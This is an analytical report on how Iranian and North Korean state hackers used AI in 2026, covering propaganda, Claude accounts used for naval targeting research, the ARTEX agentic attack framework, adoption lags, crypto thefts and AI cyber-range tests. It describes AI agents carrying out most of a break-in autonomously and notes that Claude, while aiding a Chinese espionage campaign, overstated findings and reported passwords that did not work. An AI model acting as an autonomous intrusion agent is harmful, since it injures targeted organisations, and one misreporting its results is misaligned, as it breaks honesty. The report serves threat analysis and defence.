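Recorded Future expects AI to make Iranian hackers harder to identify, because code written by a model lacks the personal habits that investigators look for. But in the known cases so far, AI use has mostly left an extra trace.

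### Looking up industrial equipment

The danger of CyberAv3ngers' 2024 research depends on what was stopping the group before. The security firm CloudSEK repeated the research with an AI agent and estimated that a hacker could go from an idea to a list of poorly protected American control systems in under five minutes. But finding such devices was not the hard part for CyberAv3ngers, which had taken over devices with default passwords in 2023, apparently without AI help.

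AI could help hackers more in working out what to do with a machine once they control it. In May 2026 a persona called Cyber Isnaad Front, which Recorded Future links to the Guards, claimed an attack on an Israeli industrial refrigeration system. The way the attackers programmed the system to fail required knowledge of both Windows and the physics of refrigerants. Most of that knowledge is in manuals, so an AI model could have supplied it, though Recorded Future found no direct evidence that one did.

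Attackers don't always need such knowledge. DomainTools examined attacks that interfered with refrigeration at about 700 French supermarkets in October 2026 and called the method trivial because the systems still had their default setup. France blamed an Iranian state-backed group, but DomainTools saw no independently verified evidence for that.

Anthropic also banned an Iran-linked account whose user was researching ships. The user had Claude help build a program to track American naval positions from public data, collected sailors' names from the captions of military photographs, and compiled "targeting handbooks" (Prokerala's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026)). The user also had Claude list known flaws in ships' satellite terminals. Anthropic could not tell whether Iran used any of this in a military operation.

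### Propaganda

Recorded Future thinks AI has helped Iran most with propaganda since the start of 2026. The best-known examples are videos that show Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu as Lego figures. Their maker, Explosive Media, told the New Yorker that AI lets it produce a two-minute video in about 24 hours. It presents itself as an independent student group but told the BBC that the Iranian government is a customer. State media spread the videos almost as soon as they appear, though Recorded Future found no proof that the state makes them.

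Iranian diplomats' accounts posted AI-made memes mocking American leaders and drew nearly a billion views in 50 days of the war. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies online extremism, found that their daily views were about 30 times the prewar level. The war itself would have drawn many more people to these accounts, so AI doesn't account for the whole increase. Another campaign used 47 fake accounts to spread videos of American funerals and weeping families. The research firm Cyabra found that hundreds of those videos probably came from two or three prompts.

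Iran also used AI to fake battlefield success. On March 1, 2026, it said it had struck the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, while an AI-generated video of the ship on fire circulated.

Much of the AI work happens before anything reaches the public. Anthropic removed accounts belonging to three state propaganda bodies, whose staff had used Claude to write campaign plans and doctrine manuals and to design systems of fake personas. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the staff had registered through VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but they repeatedly told Claude where they worked. During the war, one of the three bodies attributed false claims to Western research institutes, including CSIS. Google's September findings describe operators who create photographs of people who don't exist by having a language model write detailed instructions for an image generator, down to camera angle and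 skin texture.

Propaganda is not hacking, but in Iran the two overlap. Storm-2035, a network of fake accounts that OpenAI had earlier caught using ChatGPT, switched from Scottish independence and other Western political disputes to pro-Iranian messages within 24 hours of the first strikes. An account called Attack Alarm combined AI-made images of destruction with claims by hacking personas such as Handala. When a hack is meant to frighten people, publicity is part of the attack, and AI can produce that publicity even if people did all the hacking.

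### The war as a test

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. This gave Iran's hackers a strong reason to use whatever tools they had, though they were working under worse conditions than before.

From early February, the hacking group MuddyWater had access to the networks of an American bank, an American airport and the Israeli branch of a software company that supplies defense firms. SentinelOne warns against reading this as preparation for war, since the group may only have been spying. Nimbus Manticore introduced six new variants of its malware between February and April and kept sending fake job offers.

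The best-known attack of the war hit the medical technology company Stryker on March 11, disrupting its ordering, manufacturing and shipping around the world. Handala claimed the attack and published damage figures that Stryker has not confirmed. On April 7, six American agencies warned that hackers affiliated with Iran were tampering with internet-connected industrial controllers at government, water and energy sites, and that some victims had lost money or had to interrupt work.

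Four days later a new persona called Ababil of Minab, probably tied to the intelligence ministry, attacked Vyncs, an American vehicle-tracking service. The attackers used a database-deletion script that they had reportedly improved with ChatGPT.

Other claims proved exaggerated when analysts checked them. In June Handala said it could have cut off customers of the California Water Service. The material it published showed access to billing data and a positioning system for field crews, but no control over the water. The company found no sign of disrupted service. SentinelOne recommends requiring separate proof for claims of viewing a control screen, being able to change a setting, and causing physical damage.

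Volunteers and opportunists made the Iranian effort look even larger. DomainTools' *The Pro-Iran Hacktivist Ecosystem 2026* (2026) describes a loose crowd that rented attack tools, re-released old stolen data and repeated one another's boasts on Telegram.

Iran's internet traffic fell to about 1 percent of normal, and the cause was unclear in the early weeks. Israel reportedly bombed the headquarters of Iran's cyber forces in Tehran. CSIS thought some hackers might also have to move to less secure servers. It saw less Iranian hacking than one might have expected, although units used to making their own decisions could keep operating without their leaders.

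The hackers didn't stop, since new malware and new attacks kept appearing through the spring. It is harder to judge how much they slowed down, because the shutdown also hid events inside Iran from outside investigators. The shutdown should have cut Iranian users off from foreign chatbots too, but Ababil of Minab reportedly used ChatGPT six weeks into the war, which suggests that at least some operators kept a connection or worked from abroad.

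The evidence that AI played a part varies a great deal from one operation to the next:

| Activity in 2026 | Published evidence of AI | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Naval targeting handbooks | Anthropic's record of the account | Documented, but use in an operation unknown |
| State propaganda bodies' planning | Anthropic's records, plus posts found on Iranian platforms | Documented |
| Vyncs attack | Reported use of ChatGPT on the script | Reported |
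| MuddyWater's CHAR | Emojis in four debug strings | Inferred, fairly strong |
| Nimbus Manticore's MiniFast | Patterns in the code | Inferred |
| Rise of nearly 130 percent in phishing against Gulf countries | None tied to those emails | Presumed |
| Tampering with American industrial controllers | None | Presumed at most |
| Stryker attack | None specific to it | Presumed at most |

The best evidence that Iran uses AI is in planning, code and propaganda. There is almost no public evidence that it used AI in the wartime attacks that disrupted hospitals' suppliers and water utilities. Handala's wiping script was probably written with AI assistance, but SentinelOne did not connect it to the Stryker attack.

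### How much did AI add?

Recorded Future says AI "almost certainly" increased the speed, scale and effectiveness of Iranian operations. Nikita Shah of CSIS says cyber operations in general give an incremental edge in war, and attacks such as the one on Stryker cause little beyond short-term disruption.

These views can be reconciled because Recorded Future is judging AI's effect on Iran's methods, while Shah is judging the methods' effect on the war. If AI let Handala write a wiping program in one day instead of five, Stryker would still have suffered the same damage. Recorded Future itself found that Iran still relied on phishing, stolen passwords, disk wiping and leaks, all of which predate today's AI.

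Recorded Future's claim about effectiveness is the weakest part of its case. It supports its claims about speed and scale with Lego videos made within 24 hours and hundreds of videos made from a few prompts. For hacking, it cites the surge in phishing against Gulf countries, but a war would bring more phishing with or without AI, and the number of emails doesn't show how many people fell for them.

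The two agree more closely on propaganda. Shah called information the main battlefield of the war and listed AI among the ways Iran might step up its efforts there. She also said a rise in detected AI use could be a sign that Iranian hacking was about to increase.

SentinelOne's midyear assessment gives a reason to expect AI to improve Iran's hacking only modestly. Its analysts found that Iranian hackers mostly got in through stolen identities, trusted service providers, remote-management software and equipment left open to the internet. They expected renewed fighting to increase the hacking but not change these methods. AI can write phishing emails and help sort through the data that stolen passwords unlock. But when hackers control an administrator account that can wipe every computer in a company, better malware adds little.

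That assessment could become outdated if Iranian groups began using AI to find many new software flaws. As of November 2026, nobody had publicly reported them doing so.

### Why is there less sign of automation than in North Korea?

In early 2026, Google's records showed Iran and North Korea using AI in similar ways. Iran's APT42 used Gemini to invent personas, and a North Korean group called UNC2970 used it to research defense companies, job titles and salaries for its fake recruiters. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group had singled out groups linked to China and North Korea for using AI to find and exploit software flaws, and North Korea's APT45 was using thousands of prompts to work through known flaws. Google has not described comparable use by Iranian groups.

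Anthropic's September cases show a similar gap. AI agents did much of the work of breaking in for Russian spies, Chinese-speaking hackers, criminals and a lone French-speaking activist, while the Iranian cases mainly involved propaganda, surveillance and targeting research. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (2026) revealed a fully autonomous attack by Russian-speaking hackers on French websites. It mentioned Iran for running AI tools aimed at the Middle East, as Kahan (2026) reported in the Israeli news site ynet.

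One exception is the Iranian actor that profiled Israelis with an automated system. It also built a pipeline to make malware harder to detect, which is the kind of work Russian spies were automating.

Outsiders can see less of Iran's AI use than of North Korea's. Microsoft has ranked eight North Korean groups by how far they have adopted AI, and Genians studied a Kimsuky server for months. Nothing equivalent is public for Iran, and the internet shutdown made the country even harder to observe. Most of what outsiders know about Iranian AI use comes from chat accounts and leftover emojis, neither of which would reveal an agent running on a private server.

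But unequal coverage probably doesn't explain the whole gap between Iran and other countries, at least on American models. Google and Anthropic each tracked hackers from several countries on their own models, and in both companies' records, groups outside Iran carried out most of the automated break-ins. Anthropic says it chose its cases for being notable and new, so it could have left out cruder Iranian attempts.

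The two countries' aims partly explain the difference. North Korea's thieves gain from extra volume, whereas APT42 wants the trust of a few hundred journalists and officials and Handala wants headlines, so these two Iranian groups benefit more from a model that produces good text and images. This explanation fits the Mint Sandstorm subgroup that attacked any unpatched system it could find less well, because a tool for checking exploits in bulk would be very useful to it.

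A lack of central control might explain that remaining gap, though it could also speed up the use of AI. An Iranian contractor paid by the job has little reason to spend months building an automated system for everyone to use. Anthropic found two Iranian surveillance units, with no code or staff in common, separately using Claude to fix the same problems in the same state computer system. But a similar lack of central control seems to have helped North Korea's IT workers take up AI early. Scattered units may start using chatbots quickly but take longer to build anything bigger with them, which would fit what outsiders have seen of Iran so far.

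## How long does a new AI attack tool take to reach these programs?

North Korean hackers were using ARTEX, an AI tool that can run most of a break-in by itself, about three months after its author published it in July 2026. This is the most precisely dated case so far of hackers adopting an AI tool, because the release was public and Microsoft saw Chinese and North Korean hackers start using it within the same few months. The dates for other AI tools are much vaguer, and for Iran there is often no date at all.

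### What ARTEX does

ARTEX is an agentic attack framework written for penetration testing, which means breaking into a client's systems, with permission, to find weak spots. The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps, as Markovic (2026) explains in *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework*. The agents examine the target's systems, try known weaknesses and stolen passwords, move on to other machines and copy out data. A person has little to do after setting the goal, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026).

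ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the user connects one, such as Claude, GPT or China's DeepSeek. The FBI reports that attackers mostly choose cheap DeepSeek models. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of the security firm CrowdStrike compared the model to a car's engine and software like ARTEX to the body and wheels.

airiskexplorer's *An Inflection Point in AI-Led Cyberattacks* cites tests of Incalmo, an earlier toolkit that turns a model's general instructions into specific commands. Models using Incalmo fully took over 5 of 10 test networks and partly took over 4 more, but failed almost completely without it. Models have improved a lot since those tests and probably need less help now.

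Markovic quotes Microsoft as saying that ARTEX "does not introduce new attack techniques" and relies on existing testing tools. Its users gain speed and volume. In one case, an AI agent went from searching public code for secrets to taking data from a victim's cloud vault in five minutes. ARTEX is also noisy, because it makes many different requests in a short time and by default does nothing to hide them.

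### From GitHub to North Korea

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | A Chinese security engineer publishes ARTEX on GitHub, the main website for sharing code |
| August | Earliest misuse reported by the FBI |
| September | Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, is using it |
| Late September | A wave of attacks on South Korean banks begins |
| October 8 | The engineer withdraws the code |
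| Late October | Microsoft sees two North Korean groups, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, using it |
| November 13 | The FBI issues an alert |
| November 25 | Microsoft names six groups that use it, including China's Salt Typhoon |

The attacks that made ARTEX notorious targeted at least nine South Korean banks, and one of them, Shinhan Bank, said the attackers had compromised the personal information of about 25,000 customers, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026). In *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), published on October 7, CrowdStrike said the attacker was probably a single Chinese speaker who wanted money and had combined ARTEX with Claude.

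The next day the engineer announced that others had misused the tool, that it would get no more updates, and that its source code would no longer be public (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*). But the FBI lists archived copies, adapted versions and a commercial edition that were all still available in November. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, claimed ownership of ARTEX that month and began selling the commercial edition, though Microsoft does not connect the company to any attacks.

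Most of the visible spread came after the withdrawal. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels that owners left exposed to the internet between June and late November. About 90 percent (7,596) first appeared after October 8. Some belong to researchers studying ARTEX, so the count is a poor measure of attacks. But the timing suggests that the news from South Korea spread ARTEX faster than the withdrawal could contain it.

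### What the three months measure

Microsoft reported on October 29 that the two North Korean groups had been using ARTEX since late October. The lag was roughly three to four months, from 82 days if the engineer published it on July 31 and the groups started on October 21, to 120 days if the dates were July 1 and October 29. The lower end is more likely. The FBI describes ARTEX's popularity on GitHub "within 10 weeks" of its release, and if those ten weeks ended with the withdrawal, the release was around July 30 and the lag was about 12 or 13 weeks.

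The tool's release month is slightly uncertain. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, gave August, but twelve days later Greig gave July, as does the FBI. An August release would shorten the lag to between seven and thirteen weeks.

The end date is a bigger problem, because Microsoft can only report when it noticed the groups. Analysts had little reason to look for ARTEX before the South Korean attacks, so they could have missed a North Korean operator who tried it in August, and the true lag might be a few weeks. But ARTEX is noisy and leaves recognizable traces. Once analysts knew those traces, they could have searched older records for them, and Microsoft still dates the North Korean use to late October.

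It is also unclear how seriously the two groups were using ARTEX. The published accounts don't connect either group's use of it to a named victim. Microsoft still counted both among the users on November 25, which suggests they hadn't tried it once and dropped it. That comes closer to showing absorption than most evidence on AI tools does, but it covers only one month of use.

The three months may mostly reflect how long ARTEX took to become well known. It drew little attention when an unknown engineer published it, and the North Koreans were using it two to three weeks after CrowdStrike's report. If so, the case would resemble 2017, when somebody at a North Korean address followed an American firm's work on EternalBlue and WannaCry appeared four weeks after the leak. The two groups would then have either picked up a surviving copy or downloaded the original earlier and left it unused.

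According to IntelFusions, Microsoft took the quick uptake as a sign that North Korea will adopt new AI tools as soon as they appear. The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, because the uptake took three months and only two of the eight North Korean groups Microsoft tracks are known to have adopted ARTEX. Kimsuky isn't one of them, although its server held components for building AI agents and iTnews' *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools* (2026) presented it as a toolmaker.

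### How far ahead was China?

Storm-0940 was using ARTEX as early as September, according to IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026). That puts China-aligned hackers three to eight weeks ahead of the North Koreans. This gap is more reliable than either country's lag because the same company was looking for the same tool over the same period, so much of the delay in noticing it cancels out.

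Storm-0940 was very easy to notice. Greig reported that it made more than 111,000 failed login attempts on October 11 alone. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes how the group took over the identity of a backup application made by ConnectWise, a supplier of IT management software, and used it against the application's customers. The FBI later wrote that this gave the hackers access to more than 2,250 customers' systems. That figure is probably too high, since Microsoft said most of the group's targeting had failed. A quieter group could have used ARTEX just as early without anyone finding out.

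More Chinese groups then began using ARTEX, or at least were publicly reported to be using it. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), published on October 29, describes spies who had connected ARTEX to DeepSeek and another commercial model. Salt Typhoon, which had broken into at least eight American telecommunications companies by 2024, is the best known of the six groups in Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), but it was among the last to appear in public reports on the tool.

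Salt Typhoon may have hidden its use better or had less need for a free tool. Some Chinese hackers already had their own ways of using AI. Deepwatch summarizes a report on suspected Chinese state hackers who built AI into attacks on government systems in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. That campaign was public by about the time ARTEX came out.

In the clearest earlier case, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to run much of an espionage campaign. They targeted about 30 organizations and automated up to 90 percent of the work, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the hackers got into a few of them. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

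Claude also made mistakes that slowed the hackers down, because they had to check its results. It sometimes overstated its findings, reported passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as secret. Anthropic regarded these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, about 13 months before Microsoft saw North Koreans using ARTEX. In March 2026, halfway between the two, Microsoft had seen only early experiments with AI agents among the hackers it tracked. So China was either a few weeks or more than a year ahead of North Korea, depending on which event counts.

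Both figures can be right because they measure different things. The Chinese hackers of 2025 had to build their own framework around Claude from existing testing tools, while the North Koreans a year later could download a finished one. Before AI, North Korea also adopted other people's exploits within weeks but needed much longer for operations it had to design itself. The one-year figure is the less reliable of the two, since it compares a whole campaign with the first sighting of a tool, and a North Korean group may have built something similar that nobody found.

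### Russia's malware that asked a model for help

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported malware that it named LAMEHUG and attributed, with moderate confidence, to the Russian group Fancy Bear. Google calls it PROMPTSTEAL. The malware ran commands generated by Qwen, an open-weight model, to gather information about the infected computer and copy documents.

Alibaba had released that version of Qwen in November 2024, so Russia's lag was about eight months. No equally clear case is public for Iran or North Korea. The closest is a suspected North Korean group that abused its victims' own AI coding assistants, according to Google's November 2026 findings. Those findings came 16 months after LAMEHUG, and the method differs because the model belongs to the victim.

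The missing cases may not mean that the two countries lagged behind. An ordinary script could have done LAMEHUG's tasks, and a program that has to contact an AI service can be detected through that contact or stop working when somebody closes the account. Iranian and North Korean hackers may have read about LAMEHUG and seen no reason to copy it.

### Iran and less-watched states

Microsoft gives Iranian groups names ending in "Sandstorm", and none appears among the six ARTEX users it named. It introduced that list with the words "such as", so there may be others. By early December, about four months after the release, Iran had gone longer without a known case than North Korea had. An extra month or so means little, particularly for a country that outsiders had trouble observing for much of the year.

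Iran's closest known equivalent is an operator that Anthropic described in September 2026, who automated the profiling of hundreds of Israelis and had an automated process for making malware harder to detect. If this counts as agentic hacking, Iran was about a year behind China's Claude campaign, much like North Korea. But profiling people doesn't involve breaking into their computers, and the gap is measured to the date of Anthropic's report, when the operator may have started months earlier.

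There is little evidence about other states. Google reported in January 2025 that state-backed groups from at least 20 countries had used Gemini, so groups from at least 16 countries besides China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had used an AI model by then. The report doesn't show how many of them went on to use AI regularly.

Pakistan is a partial exception. In March 2026 the security firm Bitdefender reported that the Pakistani espionage group Transparent Tribe was using AI coding tools to mass-produce mediocre malware. Microsoft reported on Coral Sleet's AI-written malware the same month, so by this very rough measure Pakistan was about level with North Korea. Security firms have published too little about Vietnam and the Gulf states to estimate a lag for either. Western firms may also be reluctant to expose hackers who work for their own governments' partners, as Smeets suspects they are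 with Western hackers.

ARTEX makes this blind spot worse because groups that use the same tool are harder to tell apart than groups that write their own. CrowdStrike came close to identifying the South Korean banks' attacker only because it found the attacker's AI sessions, including a request for a résumé with personal details. A government with no hacking record could use ARTEX carefully and pass for another criminal.

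### Are the lags getting shorter?

The table lists the AI-era cases. "At most" means the lag runs to the date of a published report, so the real lag was probably shorter.

| Kind of tool | Obtainable from | China or Russia | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | 15 months at most | 15 months at most | 15 months at most |
| Coding agents | February 2025 (test version of Claude Code) | China, about 7 months | 13 months at most | No clear date |
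| Malware that queries a model | November 2024 (the Qwen version in LAMEHUG) | Russia, about 8 months | No clear case | No clear case |
| Agentic attack frameworks | July 2026 (ARTEX) | China, 1 to 3 months | 3 to 4 months | No known case after 4 months |

The three figures in the chatbot row are the same because they all come from Microsoft and OpenAI's joint publication of February 2024, which covered groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea together. The row therefore doesn't show which groups used chatbots first. The North Korean figure for coding agents comes from Microsoft's March 2026 account of Coral Sleet.

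There are three reasons to doubt that North Korea's program is getting much faster, even though the times in its column fall from 15 months to 13 and then to three or four.

The decline may be due to chance, since three lags unrelated to time would still come out in falling order one time in six. The order also depends on which North Korean group represents the country. Kimsuky's first known use of a coding agent was in August 2026, 18 months after the test version of Claude Code came out, and using that figure in the middle row makes the lags rise before they fall.

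Better detection could also produce the whole trend. If North Korea had always needed two months to take up a new AI tool, a reporting delay that fell from 13 months to 11 and then to one would give the same figures. Reporting delays probably did fall to some extent, since few analysts were looking for AI in hackers' work in 2023 and much of the industry was looking for ARTEX by October 2026.

The starting dates aren't comparable either. The first two rows start with the first well-known product of their kind, but the third starts with ARTEX, which wasn't the first agentic attack framework. airiskexplorer also describes Hexstrike-AI, which coordinates large numbers of specialized agents and was already in circulation by late 2025. Counting from then, North Korea took about 11 months or more to use such a tool, and its column would be 15, 13 and 11. Each figure is too uncertain for that to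 count as a decline. The first row would shrink if it began when a chatbot became reachable from North Korea, but nobody outside the country knows that date.

Groups were already adopting finished tools quickly before AI. An Iranian group used a public exploit on the day of its release in January 2023, so three months for ARTEX is not fast. ARTEX does much more than a single exploit, but it takes more effort to set up, since the user has to supply a model and servers and the original has a Chinese-language interface. The clearest change since EternalBlue is that a downloaded tool can now carry out more of an attack.

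A fairer test would follow several similar tools from release and measure how far each country's hackers trail the first users, with the same companies monitoring throughout. There may soon be enough cases for such a test. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that both state hackers and criminals are increasingly using frameworks that coordinate several AI agents. On December 5 the FBI followed its first alert with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) ("super intelligence" is its term for AI), which gives ARTEX as one of several examples. If North Korean groups trail the first users of the next such framework by days, after trailing Storm-0940 by weeks, that would be better evidence of a shrinking lag than anything in the table.

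## Has AI made these programs more successful?

AI has very probably made Iranian and North Korean hackers more active, but no published figure measures how much more successful it has made them. North Korea stole far more money in 2026 than in any earlier year, but most of it came from one company in one evening, and nobody has confirmed that AI helped.

In 2026, Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, stopped 57 North Korean attempts to break in, then lost about $6.3 billion on October 29 to one it didn't stop, according to *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026). The number of attempts measures the program's activity, while the amount stolen measures its success. Measuring how much AI helped would require knowing how the same hackers would have done without it.

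Iran's spying and sabotage yield no yearly totals, so the best outcome to test is North Korea's theft of cryptocurrency.

### Thefts by year

Firms such as Chainalysis and TRM Labs trace stolen cryptocurrency through public transaction records. Chainalysis estimated that North Korea stole a record $2.02 billion in 2025, about 60 percent of all cryptocurrency stolen worldwide, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea Steals Over $2bn in Crypto in 2025*. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* puts the country's 2026 thefts at $7.4 billion as of October 30.

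Chainalysis' own figures also imply that North Korea stole about $6.5 billion or more in 2026. The company counted $13.24 billion in North Korean thefts from 2021 to October 29, 2026, as Lee (2026) reported on the Korean news site iNews24. It had earlier put the total for all years up to December 2025 at a little over $6.7 billion.

| Year | Estimated total | Largest theft | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
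| 2024 | $1.19 billion | DMM Bitcoin, $0.31 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 2025 | $2.02 billion | Bybit, $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 2026, to October 30 | $7.4 billion | Binance, $6.36 billion | $1.0 billion |

The three totals come from different sources (the 2024 figure is from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team), so they are only roughly comparable. Even so, the totals rise steeply, while the last column falls and then rises. Excluding the Bybit theft, the total fell by almost half in 2025, and any claim that AI produced that year's record would have to account for this drop.

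The remaining $1.0 billion for 2026 also came mostly from a few thefts. KelpDAO lost $291 million and Drift $285 million, both in April. TRM Labs' figures for the five largest thefts imply that another exchange, Bitget, lost roughly $350 million. That leaves roughly $100 million for all of North Korea's other thefts in ten months. The pattern in 2025 was similar. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* attributes 79 incidents to North Korea that year, and the 78 besides Bybit averaged about $7 million.

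Averages have the same problem, because one very large theft can raise them without any improvement in skill. Lee gives Chainalysis' average North Korean theft as $50.65 million in 2021 and $185.65 million in 2026. If Chainalysis' total for 2026 is close to TRM Labs' $7.4 billion, that average implies about 40 thefts, and the 39 besides Binance would average about $26 million. That is about half the 2021 average, which still includes that year's largest theft.

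North Korea's share of all cryptocurrency theft is a slightly better measure, because it is less sensitive to prices and to the growth of the industry. It rose from 7 percent in 2020 to 85 percent in 2026, by TRM Labs' count, and EconoTimes' *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (2026) cites 89 percent from Chainalysis. The share would have been about 30 percent in 2025 without Bybit and about 44 percent in 2026 without Binance. That rise from 30 to 44 percent is the best sign in the theft data that North Korea has been doing better against ordinary targets too, but it rests on three large thefts. Other thieves can also use AI, so a rising share doesn't show that AI was the reason.

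Theft totals also overstate what North Korea keeps. By November 3, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45 percent of the loss. The thieves hurried to avoid this and, according to Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026), swapped $325 million in stablecoins, which the issuers can freeze, for only $285 million in another currency that nobody can freeze.

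### Did AI help rob Binance?

The theft from Binance took about five months. In June, a Binance engineer looking for a popular AI coding tool downloaded a malicious installer instead. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the hackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September, they approached another engineer with a job offer from a company that didn't exist. He went through several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, and downloaded a coding test that contained malware, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026).

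On October 20, the hackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they emptied the wallets. That internal tool is the only AI Binance has described in the attack.

The hackers may well have used other AI. Security experts told Bloomberg that North Korean hackers may be using models to research targets, find weaknesses and deceive employees, citing the complexity and precision of the recent attacks. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, notes that this assessment is unconfirmed. The FBI blames the theft on TraderTraitor, which Microsoft calls Jade Sleet. North Korea denies the accusation. Microsoft gives the group its highest rating for AI adoption, so it would be surprising if the group had used no AI in five months of work.

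TraderTraitor was stealing large sums through social engineering before it had today's chatbots. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, it stole about $625 million from the Ronin Network after sending a senior engineer a fake job offer on LinkedIn. In 2025 it reached Bybit through the laptop of a developer at another company (Gerut, 2026, *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year*). For the Drift theft in 2026, North Korea hired intermediaries to attend conferences in person for six months and deposited millions of dollars to win trust. The methods became more elaborate over these four years, but much of that came from patience and money, which a language model doesn't supply.

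The size of the loss also depends heavily on the victim. Hackers who can approve withdrawals get whatever is in the wallets, and Binance had more in its wallets than Bybit did. The largest exchange is presumably harder to break into than a small one, so the Binance theft is some evidence of greater skill, but stealing $6.3 billion rather than $1.5 billion doesn't show that the hackers were four times as skilled.

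### Fake employees are a better case for AI

In the year to mid-2025, CrowdStrike counted more than 320 companies that had hired North Korean IT workers. A single event is less likely to distort this measure of success. Fortune reported at the time that the count had risen 220 percent, which implies about 100 companies the year before.

It is much easier to argue that AI contributed here, because the workers use models for most steps of the scheme, including doing the job itself. If some of them couldn't have kept their jobs without a model, part of the count reflects uplift in the strict sense.

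How much AI contributed to the rise is unknown. Employers became much more suspicious of remote applicants over those two years, so better detection could explain much of the rise. North Korea may also have sent out more workers. The number of companies is an imperfect measure of what the scheme earns, since a worker who lasts two years brings in much more than one fired in a week. Figures for how long workers kept their jobs and how many jobs each one held, before and after they began using AI, would be much more informative than a larger count of companies.

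### What tests of the models show

A controlled trial measures uplift directly by comparing how people do on hacking tasks with and without an AI model. Meta ran one in 2024, when it released its Llama 3 model. It had 62 volunteers, half of them with experience in offensive security, attempt one challenge with only the internet and a similar one with both the internet and the model. Neither the experts nor the novices did significantly better with the model. This is the right comparison for measuring uplift, but the result is a poor guide to current uplift because the model was much weaker than those of 2026.

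In most of the more recent tests, the model works alone. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must break into from start to finish. Before April 2026, no publicly released model had finished AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones. On December 1, AISI published results for a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the office network of a fictional firm with valuable research.

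Earlier ranges had a chain of planted weaknesses. Zero Energy has no planted weaknesses, and AISI designed it with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defense agency, to follow many good security practices. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the testers turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer can get from them.

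| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

The fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. AISI also saw the two Astra models form hypotheses about the network, test them and build their own tools, which no model had done in its ranges before. Twelve runs is a small sample, since a model with a 78 percent success rate would still succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty. But the three models came out between July and November, so models went from no successes to near-certain success within a few months.

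*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, reports a large but incomplete improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. In Irregular's FrontierCyber test, models try to find new flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any in the top category, Elite. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so Irregular's labels don't closely match how difficult the challenges are for models.

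AISI notes that its test ranges have lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy also has no security team, cloud systems or real users, and a configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI says the results don't show whether a model could avoid detection or cause harm in a live network. It also calls them "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools or more money might improve the same models' results.

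### A novice's gain and a practiced unit's gain

A model that can break into a network alone raises a novice's success rate almost to its own. A practiced unit gains less, because it would often have succeeded anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that a novice gets into a certain kind of network 5 percent of the time without AI and 60 percent with it, while a North Korean team goes from 80 percent to 85 percent. Using a trial with novices to estimate the team's gain would give 55 percentage points instead of 5.

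Trials also measure the technical part of an attack, which often isn't the slow part. The Binance theft took about 150 days, and the hackers spent all but the last nine finding the right people and winning their trust. In those nine days, they went from taking over the two developers' systems to taking the money. A perfect hacking agent that cut the nine days to one would have shortened the operation by about 5 percent.

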